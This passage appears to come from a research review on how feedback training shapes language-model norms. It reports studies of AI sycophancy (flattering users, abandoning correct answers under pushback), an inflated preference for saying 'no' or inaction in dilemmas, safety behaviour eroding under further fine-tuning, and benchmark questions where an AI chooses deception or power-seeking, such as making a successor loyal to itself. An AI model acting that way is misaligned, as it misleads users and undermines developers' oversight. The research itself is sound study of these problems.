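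These experiments therefore leave open whether feedback is unable to change covert associations or just wasn't aimed at them. To find out, researchers could write requests for career advice, each in both dialects. For each request, they would choose one suitable answer and, for both versions, mark it as better than answers that rely on a stereotype about either group of speakers. They would then train separate copies of one base model on these comparisons, on the same number of ordinary ones, and on comparisons that oppose racism only when the prompt names race.

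The crucial tests would use material unlike the training data, such as personality traits, verdicts and features of AAE that the career questions didn't contain. If the targeted training reduced bias there as well as in career advice, the earlier feedback had targeted something else. If it made career advice fair but left the other associations unchanged, that would support the view that feedback hides inherited norms. If it didn't change the career advice, the training was probably too weak to show anything. The researchers would also have to measure word probabilities, because a model that had only learned to decline such questions would look unbiased.

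Sun and colleagues' work with 431 examples is the closest thing to this experiment so far, and its results support the explanation that earlier training did not target the bias. But the examples were demonstrations rather than feedback, and they corrected how a model interpreted two ambiguous words. Prejudice against a dialect may be harder to change because it doesn't depend on such a misunderstanding.

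## Norms that feedback introduces or strengthens

Feedback that leaves dialect prejudice in place can still change other norms, sometimes unintentionally. The best-studied example is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and go along with their beliefs.

### How a liking for agreement becomes a norm of agreeing

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest two reasons in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). An agreeable answer can feel more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. A rater may also share the user's mistaken belief, and Shapira and colleagues expect this to matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

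The reward model learns the raters' preference for agreement from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Training with a weak KL penalty then amplifies this preference, as it did the raters' mild preference for the ending in which Todd answers.

Training can make a model more sycophantic even if its reward model scores corrections higher on average. The result depends on how the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers compares with the same average over the corrections, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. When β is small, a few high-scoring answers can dominate these averages. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is charmingly written, scores 2. The agreeing answers average only 0.2. If the model starts out agreeing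 half the time, training with β at 1 reduces agreement to 38%, but training with β at 0.25 raises it to 85%, and nearly all of those agreeing answers are charmingly written.

To find out how often reward models favor agreement, researchers added a user's wrong guess to factual questions. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers endorsing the guess and 64 correcting it, and public reward models scored them. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

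The preference data itself favors validating answers only modestly. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice, 99 of them from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings. The preferred answers were more emotionally validating and less direct, but no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred answers in three datasets were somewhat more validating, with many ties, and that the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A rater who rewards sympathy for a grieving user isn't rewarding flattery, but a model might generalize from sympathy to flattery.

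Users, like raters, seem to prefer sycophantic answers. In the experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), such answers made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair a relationship, yet people trusted and relied on the AI more. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including models behind the leading chat products of September 2026. All of them gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

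### Whether base models already flatter

If raters taught models to flatter, base models should flatter less. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes conflicting early results. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, a writer known as nostalgebraist reran one of their tests and found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models, while later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

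In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on three open models after each stage of training. In the first, users describe their beliefs and ask which of two opinions the model supports. The second uses *ELEPHANT*'s measures of flattery in personal advice. In the third, the user argues against the model's correct answer to a mathematical or medical question. Other language models judged the responses. The table averages the three models' scores.

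| Behavior | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |
| Gives up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |

The base models already leaned toward agreeing with users, since a model that ignored users' beliefs would side with them about half the time. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the later increase in agreement. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase came during reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94%.

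These results don't fully rule out human feedback as a cause, since SFT demonstrations often come from models that were trained on human ratings. Another test of OLMo 3 points to preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter version's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO, although the comparisons the paper examined came from models, not human raters.

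Yao and colleagues think some of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. Whether an answer changes depends on how strongly the model favored it beforehand and how far the user's claim shifts the model. They measure both in log-odds. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong answer, B, 20%. The right answer leads by ln 3, or 1.1. After the user writes "I think the answer is B", the probabilities become 35% and 45%, so the right answer trails by 0.25. The claim has shifted the log-odds by 1.35, enough to change the answer. A post-trained model that starts at 95% and 1% has a lead of 4.55. The same shift would reduce that lead to 3.2 and leave the answer unchanged, so a count of changed answers would miss the claim's influence.

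In tests of 13 versions of five models, every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source, so this habit comes from pretraining. It may appear very early. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which OLMo 2 began following suggested answers within a few billion tokens.

Post-training made models more likely to back down in conversation. When the user replied "I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers. Every post-trained version dropped correct answers more often than its base model did, regardless of how certain it had been. When the user named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up answers they were confident in nearly as often as answers they were unsure of, which looks more like obedience than a response to evidence. Yang and colleagues tested base models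 that gave way much more readily, but those models faced up to four rebuttals, and the later ones included reasons and citations.

Post-training therefore plausibly introduced the norm of backing down when someone objects without giving a reason. But plenty of text features shop assistants who apologize to customers who are wrong. If training selects a character from those the model learned from text, it may have selected one who already behaved this way.

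### Training on general helpfulness

Agreeableness may also explain some odd results in an earlier study. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) used SFT, PPO and DPO to train Pythia models, a family of small open models, on the human comparisons in HH-RLHF. They then tested the models on five subjects that general preference data often barely covers. The scores below are for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. Lower scores are better, except for truthfulness.

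| Measure | Base | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity after toxic prompts (0 to 1) | 0.506 | 0.541 | 0.597 | 0.497 |
| Stereotypes the model agreed with | 37.5% | 86.0% | 100% | 80.1% |
| Immoral acts it failed to recognize | 37.8% | 21.1% | 20.5% | 53.9% |
| Truthfulness questions it got right | 37.9% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 30.5% |
| Private details it revealed | 91.7% | 91.8% | 92.9% | 91.1% |

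After SFT and PPO, the model scored better on ethics but far worse on stereotypes, and a greater readiness to say "yes" would produce both changes. The stereotype test asked whether the model agreed with a biased statement, so "yes" was always the bad answer. The ethics test asked whether an act was against human morality, and every act in it was wrong, so "yes" was always the good answer. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the stereotype results, suggesting that the helpfulness comparisons made the models more inclined to agree with users' claims. A readiness to say "yes" explains DPO's results less well, because DPO made the model agree with more stereotypes but recognize fewer immoral acts.

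The base model already agreed with over a third of the stereotypes before this training. The training may have strengthened the prejudice, or may only have made the model more likely to agree with stereotypes it was shown.

### A preference for inaction

Commercial assistants tend to answer "no" in moral dilemmas. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four of them with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. People tend to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing, which is called omission bias. The assistants showed a stronger omission bias than the people did.

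The difference is clearest in dilemmas that set self-interest against helping others, such as whether to quit a job that you hate but that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required no action.

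The tendency to say "no" is a separate bias. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, some questions were about doing something and others were about not doing it. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

To trace the two biases, the team compared versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan reports that Meta's chat version had a strong omission bias and a tendency to answer "no", while the pretrained model had neither. Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments, also had neither, so further training doesn't always produce these biases. Maier attributes them to the effort to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot.

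The evidence doesn't show that human feedback in particular causes the biases, though. It comes from one model family and treats Meta's SFT and preference training as a single step. A base model that answered almost at random would also show neither bias. The paper says only that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning for chatbots.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, attribute models' biases more to pretraining than to finetuning. They studied two models, T5 and OLMo, whose biases had sometimes moved in opposite directions during instruction tuning. One test measures how much a believable conclusion sways a model's judgment of an argument's logic, on a scale from −1 to 1. Tuning had moved T5 from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32. They then trained versions of each model on its own instruction data and on the other's. Across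 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did.

They tested only instruction tuning, not preference training, but their results are compatible with Cheung's. Post-training can bring out a bias that the base model barely shows, while pretraining affects which biases appear and in which direction.

Newer tests show that the preference for inaction varies widely between models. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, for example, a friend will put down an injured deer only if you tell them to, while in the second version the friend will do it unless you step in. A model that answers "no" to both versions has chosen inaction regardless of the outcome. Random answers would produce this pattern 25% of the time. Gemma 3 12B produced it in 55% of dilemmas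 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in only 6%. Gemini more often chose to act in both versions, doing so in 23% of dilemmas.

Larger models showed the pattern less than smaller ones from the same family. For Llama 3.1, it fell from 49% with 8 billion parameters to 11% with 70 billion. Raters' preferences alone therefore probably don't determine how strong the bias is. The benchmark can't distinguish a reluctance to act from a habit of answering "no", because inaction always corresponds to "no".

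### Cooperation and human choices in games

Norms also affect how a model predicts people will behave. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 open base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. They used 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games, including bargaining, negotiation and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each decision, they recorded the probability each model gave to each option, then correlated these probabilities with people's choices.

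The base model predicted people's choices better than the post-trained model in 213 of 235 comparisons, but in games where each player chooses only once, the post-trained model did better in 57 of 71. The same reversal happened within games. In bargaining, post-trained models predicted better in the first round, by 61 comparisons to 32, but base models did better from the second round onward, by 82 to 4. The chat format can't explain the base models' advantage, because they still did better by about five to one when both versions received the same format.

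The researchers argue that raters approve of cooperation and fairness, so training leads models to expect approved behavior instead of bluffing and retaliation. The results from one-shot games fit this explanation less well than the researchers suggest. In those games, post-trained models came closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice, with an average correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.28 for base models. But in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which few raters would call cooperative. Training may instead have moved the models toward textbook answers, which they could learn as easily from demonstrations as from raters.

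The Cosmos Institute essay interprets the results as a narrowing of the range of human behavior that models inherit, with no new norm added. This is plausible because people sometimes play as the textbooks recommend. But better or worse predictions don't show how a model would play.

In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for 200 rounds. They used base, SFT and later versions of seven models. Some of the later versions had learned from preferences and others from automatic rewards. In one game, players can pay to give the others a total benefit larger than the payment. When the models could see the last 40 rounds, the base versions paid about 54% of the time, the SFT versions 14% and the later versions 10%.

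Post-training also made models' cooperation fall more when they saw a longer history. Across six games, showing 40 past rounds instead of two reduced cooperation by about one percentage point in the base models, eight after SFT and 11 after later training. Developers are unlikely to want this change in an assistant, and most of it occurred during SFT.

The base models may not have had a norm of cooperation before feedback training. They paid between 53% and 54% of the time whether the benefit was large or small, so they could have been choosing almost at random. The decline in cooperation also contrasts with the altruism that Cheung's team found when it asked assistants about single dilemmas. A model may favor generosity when asked what somebody should do, but withhold it after many rounds with another player.

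### Survey opinions and the raters' own views

Raters could also pass on their political and social opinions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) found that base models' survey answers were closest to those of lower-income and moderate Americans, while the answers of models trained with feedback were closer to those of liberal, wealthier and better-educated Americans. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart describe the effect as a collapse of diverse opinions toward those of specific groups. They also cite a 2025 study by Suh and colleagues in which post-trained models were much worse than base models at predicting public opinion when given no examples.

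Training can exaggerate the majority view, so the predictions could get worse even if the models still favored the same side. The shift toward particular groups is harder to explain by exaggeration. However, the tuned models had learned from demonstrations as well as from raters, so raters' feedback may not be the only cause of that shift.

Researchers at Stanford tested whether a model can pick up raters' opinions from conversations that don't mention those opinions. They took about 600 comparisons from raters in each of four countries (the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico), using only conversations without a set political or moral topic. They used DPO to train a separate copy of a small Qwen model on each country's comparisons, then compared the models' answers to international survey questions with those of people in each country.

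No model reliably matched opinion in its own raters' country better than the other models did. The estimated advantage ranged from −0.033 for Chile to 0.022 for the United States, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and all four confidence intervals included zero. Every model was closest to American and British opinion, even those with Chilean or Mexican raters. The base model's existing opinions may have outweighed the feedback, but comparing the four copies can't show whether training moved them all in the same direction. Feedback did affect style slightly in two models. The one with American raters used more colons, and the one with British raters used more question marks.

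Neutral comparisons can pass on a trait when one model supplies the preferred answers and another the rejected ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that, across 15 such pairings, the natural logarithm of the first model's sycophancy rate divided by the second's strongly predicted how sycophantic the trained model became. If the first model is sycophantic 40% of the time and the second 10%, the value is 1.39. If the two rates are equal, it is zero.

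In those experiments, every comparison favored the same model's habits over the other's. Raters from one country don't favor their political opinions nearly as consistently when they compare neutral answers, so their comparisons probably contain a much weaker signal of those opinions. 600 comparisons may be too few for a model to learn it.

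## Whether the effects of feedback survive further training

Norms that a model learns from feedback may not last, because developers and their customers often train the model further, for instance on legal documents or a new programming language. The effect of this training is evidence of whether the feedback replaced a norm the model had learned from text or only suppressed it. A replacement should persist while the model learns something unrelated, whereas a suppressed norm might return.

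Suppose feedback has taught a model to write endings in which Todd answers his parents' call, and a company then trains the model on tax forms. If the model goes back to endings in which Todd ignores the call, it can't have learned to do so from the tax forms, so the old norm was probably still stored. Training on stories full of ignored calls would be a much weaker test, because the model could relearn the norm from those stories.

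### Resistance and rebound

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, make the most detailed case that training after pretraining doesn't last. They describe language models as elastic. They claim that a pretrained model tends to keep the distribution of outputs it learned in pretraining (resistance), and that it returns to that distribution faster if later training has moved it further away (rebound).

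To test resistance, the researchers trained three Llama base models on demonstrations and saved a copy after each third of the training. Each copy answered a set of new prompts. The researchers then trained earlier copies to imitate the answers of later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Training later copies to imitate earlier ones produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons across three datasets. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.167 when the third copy imitated the first and 0.235 in the other direction. On safety data, the two losses were nearly equal, at 0.285 and 0.288.

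This is weak evidence of a pull toward pretraining. The loss depends on how predictable the answers are as well as on how much the model has to change, so earlier copies may have written text that is easier to imitate. A later copy had also been through the earlier stage. None of the comparisons tested a return to the base model.

Ji and colleagues tested rebound by training Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They used a classifier to measure how often the models' own reviews were positive. Models trained on more positive reviews started with a higher share of positive reviews, but that share fell faster and ended lower. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as resistance becoming the dominant effect once a model is close to its pretrained distribution. They found the same pattern with safe and unsafe answers,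 and with film reviews when the models trained on the negative ones first.

Rebound was stronger in larger models. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. A 72-billion-parameter model also rebounded. Rebound was also stronger with more pretraining in TinyLlama, a small open model tested in versions pretrained on 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens.

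The experiments didn't test norms taught by feedback. The first stage always used demonstrations, and only some of the reversals used preference training (DPO). The second stage taught the opposite of the first, so the models would have become more negative whatever they had kept from pretraining. Very positive models fell faster partly because they started higher. That doesn't explain why they ended up lower, but training on 10,000 reviews also teaches a model a lot about writing reviews, which may have helped them learn from the negative ones.

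### The argument from data compression

Ji and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect these results. Their argument starts from the fact that a good predictor of text can also compress it, by giving likely text a short code. Text that the model assigns probability p needs about −log₂ p bits, which is the pretraining penalty measured in bits. Training a model to predict its data is therefore equivalent to training it to store the data in as few bits as possible.

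The theory treats a model as a single compressor for three pooled datasets: a very large one representing pretraining, a small one representing alignment training, and an even smaller one that acts as a disturbance. Under the theorem, as the disturbance grows, compression of the small dataset changes faster than compression of the large one, by a factor proportional to the ratio of their sizes. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer one stretches less. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts this account and attributes rebound to a restoring force that grows stronger as the model deviates further from pretraining.

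A simpler argument gives the same ratio. If a compressor already uses as few bits as possible, no small change can reduce the total, so bits saved on one dataset have to be paid for on the other. With a million pretraining stories and a thousand alignment stories, this means that for small changes

1,000,000 × (change in bits per pretraining story) + 1,000 × (change in bits per alignment story) = 0

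If a disturbance adds a tenth of a bit to the encoding of each alignment story, it removes a ten-thousandth of a bit from the encoding of each pretraining story. Each alignment story becomes about 7% less probable, and each pretraining story about 0.007% more probable.

But the equation also allows the reverse, in which a disturbance saves a tenth of a bit per alignment story and adds a ten-thousandth of a bit per pretraining story. The sizes of the datasets determine how much compression changes for each one, but not which one is compressed less well. According to the theorem, both change in the same direction, which is impossible at this starting point because the two terms have to cancel. The paper also subtracts the compression rate from a constant, so a higher result means better compression, but then interprets a higher result as worse compression. The ratio still holds despite these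 errors, but it does not imply that disturbances favor pretraining.

The proof also relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that a model captures the first few tokens of every text perfectly and nothing after them, and that larger models capture more tokens. The datasets must be independent of one another, and the probabilities of the texts in each must follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are much more common than the rest. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the theory's main limitation.

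### Training order and learning rate

A more basic problem is that pooling the datasets ignores the order of training. Suppose Todd answers the call in 10% of the million pretraining stories and in all of the thousand alignment stories. A compressor for the pooled data would give the answered call a probability of 10.1%, barely above the pretraining rate. In practice, training on the thousand alignment stories can change a model much more than this because it comes last. For the same reason, later training can undo that change, even if the model has no particular tendency to return to its pretraining behavior.

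*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows how much the order of training data matters. Ordinary fine-tuning made a 14-billion-parameter model perform worse than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Mixing in data similar to what the model had learned from earlier nearly eliminated this forgetting. The theory can't represent this difference because it treats all data as arriving together.

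It also leaves out the learning rate. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained chat models on harmless instructions and tested them with harmful requests. Better training settings, such as larger batches and a lower learning rate, reduced unsafe responses from 16% to under 5% without making the model less useful. Another harmless dataset of about the same size caused no unsafe responses. The pretraining and alignment data were the same throughout, so their relative size can't explain these differences. The researchers identified refusals by keywords, a crude measure.

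*DataRx* (2026) found that Mistral lost much of its safety training when trained further, even at a low learning rate. Mistral started with the weakest safety behavior of the tested models, so how well a norm survives probably depends on how firmly the earlier training established it.

The TinyLlama results also have a rival explanation. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining makes models more sensitive to changes of any kind. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models (15 to 90 million parameters), the models that had trained for longer lost more of their ability to predict ordinary web text. If more pretraining made the pretrained distribution more resistant to change, those models should have lost less. TinyLlama may therefore have rebounded faster because extra pretraining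 had made it more fragile in general.

Springer and colleagues found that, after instruction tuning, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse on several tests than an earlier checkpoint pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They didn't see this in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, so the effect may require a lot of text relative to the model's size. TinyLlama, another small model, was also trained on 3 trillion tokens.

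### Whether only norms revert

If lightly trained skills of any kind fade under further training, the fading of a norm is little evidence about norms in particular. The film review results already suggest this, since a positive tone about films is not a moral standard. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the rebound experiments with newer Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models and extended them to emergent misalignment. Models trained on safe answers quickly returned to their starting behavior when the training was reversed, and so did models trained on bad advice and then on good advice. The return was rapid whether the first stage was short or long.

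Their theory explains this without referring to pretraining. Each step of supervised fine-tuning raises or lowers an answer's probability according to the difference between its frequency in the new data and its current probability in the model. Huang and colleagues separate the two parts and call the one that depends on the model's current probabilities the rebound force. In the simplest case, with one-token answers, it is

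rebound = −s × Σa² + (1 − s) × Σb²

Here s is the share of wanted answers, a is the probability of each wanted answer given that the answer is wanted, and b is the same for unwanted answers. A negative rebound lowers s. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time, and its other answers are spread evenly over ten options. If it always refuses in the same words, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.89. If its refusals are spread evenly over ten wordings, the rebound is −0.08. If it refused only 10% of the time, again with ten wordings, the rebound would be +0.08, which would raise the refusal rate.

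The formula does not include what the model was like before. It predicts that extreme behavior is unstable in either direction, and more so if the model learned it from repetitive examples. As predicted, models that had learned to refuse with a single sentence lost the habit faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the later data were general instructions unrelated to safety. This experiment is closer to the test with tax forms than the film reviews were, and it suggests that the effects of feedback would last longer if the feedback covered a wide variety of answers. However, the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers checked its qualitative predictions without measuring the forces themselves.

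Further training can also weaken a model's abilities. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) took models that were already assistants, trained them on one task and tested them on others, including mathematics and two sets of safety questions. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on general knowledge questions with demonstrations from a larger model, its average score on the other tests fell by 38.5 percentage points. When it trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO) and automatic rewards, it improved more on the target task and lost nothing on the others. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 14.6 points with demonstrations and 0.2 points with reinforcement learning.

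Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. The important factor was that the model learned from its own recent answers. Even supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new examples at the start of each pass through the data. This matches what Shenfeld and colleagues found, but other results cast doubt on their claim that forgetting depends on the KL distance from the starting model. Chen and colleagues report that this relationship doesn't always hold, and *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that on one dataset a larger distance often went with less forgetting, although it compared only six versions of each model.

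Whether a norm taught by feedback survives depends heavily on the kind of training that follows. A norm that disappears after supervised fine-tuning might have survived reinforcement learning on the same task, so its disappearance doesn't prove that feedback had only hidden the model's earlier norm.

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) calculate when reinforcement learning on a different goal should leave a norm unchanged. At the optimum, the norm changes only if following it is correlated with earning the reward. Suppose half of a model's answers to a math problem are correct, and 90% of the correct answers and 90% of the incorrect ones are polite. Rewarding correctness alone leaves politeness at 90%. If 85% of correct answers and 95% of incorrect ones were polite, politeness would fall toward 85%.

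The calculation applies to one prompt at a time, so it can't predict how training on math problems affects answers to harmful requests. To find out, the team tested Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on five sets of harmful requests. Reinforcement learning on math or code maintained or improved their safety. But three of the six models trained this way started from base versions, so their safe behavior had not come from a feedback stage.

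### How much standard post-training erases

The replacement view requires that post-training can remove things a model learned from text. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) measured how often it removes knowledge. The researchers compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after training. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before but not after, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. Averages would have hidden these losses, because a model can forget one fact while learning another.

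Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, and larger models forgot less. Training base models to reason had similar effects. These losses are much smaller than those in many experiments designed to study forgetting, which suggests that most of what a model learns from text survives ordinary post-training. The losses were largest for questions about culture and general knowledge. Culture is the category closest to social norms, but a question about a custom tests whether a model knows the norm, not whether it acts on it. Harmon and colleagues also caution that a model may still have the knowledge but fail to produce it.

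Behavior seems less likely than knowledge to survive further training. *CapTrack* (2026) tracked what models lost when adapted to fields such as law, and found the largest losses in behavioral preferences, including how helpful and complete their answers were. DPO largely preserved factual knowledge, while instruction tuning reduced it by about 4% in Llama models and 11% in Gemma models. Norms may therefore be among the first things to change in further training, whichever training stage produced them.

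### Stored norms and norms that are easy to relearn

If a model quickly returns to an old norm, it could have kept the norm, or the norm could just be easy to relearn. Huang and colleagues came closest to distinguishing these explanations. They trained models on one kind of answer, reversed the training until the models behaved as they had at the start, and then taught them the first kind again. Models that had spent longer in the first stage relearned faster, although all behaved alike when the relearning began.

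The earlier training also had a lasting effect on the models' probabilities. Before any safety training, Gemma 2 2B gave the safe answers an average log-probability of −1.38 per token. After 1,024 steps of safety training and a full reversal of its effect on behavior, the average was −1.04, which makes each token about 40% more probable. With only 128 steps of safety training, it was −1.15. Another model wrote the safe answers, so some of the increase may come from Gemma keeping that model's phrasing without keeping the norm.

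A pull toward pretraining could explain why the behavior returned, but not why the traces grew with the length of the first stage. The traces show that norms a model learns later can also persist without appearing in its behavior. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reaches a similar conclusion from how a model's loss on harmful content varies with its weights. It argues that further training leaves safety behaviors "not erased but shifted" to less influential parts of the model. If both old and new norms leave traces, the quick return of an old norm is poor evidence that it was the model's real one.

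These results don't establish how long norms from pretraining last, because Huang and colleagues exclude pretraining from their theory and always used fine-tuning as the first stage in their experiments. To measure relearning properly, researchers need a comparison model that never had the norm. Liu, Xu and colleagues had such a model for political leanings set in SFT, and found that a reversed leaning came back more easily than a new one formed. To test an inherited norm, researchers would have to pretrain two models, one on text that contains the norm and one on text without it, then give both the same feedback against the norm and the same unrelated training afterwards. If the norm reappeared only in the model pretrained on text containing it, the feedback had not removed it.

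## Whether changing the training text works better than feedback

Several teams have run experiments close to this one. They changed the training text about some kind of conduct, then gave every version of the model the same post-training. If norms learned from text dominate, changing the text should affect behavior more than correcting the model afterwards, and the effect should outlast post-training. If feedback can replace those norms, the versions should end up behaving alike.

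The formula for the optimum predicts something in between, depending on the strength of the KL penalty. In the earlier example, 60% of raters prefer the ending in which Todd answers. Suppose developers first rewrite enough stories to raise that ending's share from 10% to 50%. If the KL penalty is strong, the model produces the ending 69% of the time after feedback, compared with 20% without the rewriting. If the penalty is weak, the figures are 98% and 86%, so the rewriting makes a much smaller difference.

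### Tagging text as good or bad

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. The aims were to avoid toxic language, keep personal details private and follow the Python style guide. Despite the paper's title, the scores came from a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal details and a style checker, not from human raters.

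The most successful method overall was conditional training. A program scores each sentence or line of code and places a "good" marker before it if the score is high enough and a "bad" marker if it isn't. The model then learns to predict all of the text, bad sentences included, along with the markers. To get good text from the finished model, developers start it off with the "good" marker. By Bayes' rule, a model that has learned this perfectly writes text with the probability

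P(text | good) = P(text) × P(good | text) / P(good)

Suppose 10% of Todd's endings have him answer, and the program marks 95% of those and 5% of the others as good. The model would then have Todd answer 68% of the time after the "good" marker and ignore the call more than 99% of the time after the "bad" marker. Conditional training keeps both norms and lets developers choose between them by choosing the marker.

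With ordinary pretraining, the models' text had an average toxicity of 0.0141 according to the classifier. Conditional training reduced this to 0.0011. The team also took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through pretraining and used the scores only for the rest of it. On the personal details task, where lower is better, the result was 0.0013 with scores throughout, 0.0018 with scores for the last half and 0.0023 with scores for the last tenth. The models trained with scores throughout were also much more resistant to prompts designed to make them reveal such details.

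However, those models also saw two to ten times as much scored text, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of starting early from the benefit of more feedback. The late feedback also used supervised training. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it didn't perform as well. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how conditional training compares with well-tuned RLHF.

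### Stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models learn how an AI should behave from what people write about AI. Under the persona selection model, a language model learns to play characters from text, so stories about treacherous machines could affect the assistant it plays.

The team compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text. For another, the researchers replaced the roughly 9% of the text that a keyword filter had flagged, which removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus documents about AI systems that behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. Other language models wrote these documents as news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. The documents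 made up about 1% of the training text.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The team based the other 1,503 on a textbook and wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

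| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it also worked on the textbook questions. Adding bad examples had a smaller effect, which didn't extend to those questions.

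All four models then went through SFT on about two million conversations and DPO on 270,000 comparisons. This followed the recipe for OLMo 3, whose comparisons come from models, not human raters. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model that had read ordinary text chose the misaligned action on 34% of the matched questions. The one that had read about well-behaved AI did so on 9%. The gap had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 25, or from odds about eight times as high to odds about five times as high. (The prompts before and after post-training may have differed, so this is a rough comparison.)

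This is good evidence that the effect of text can outlast ordinary post-training, but the post-training barely addressed the norms being tested. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in the post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous user requests, while the test questions concerned deception and power-seeking by an AI.

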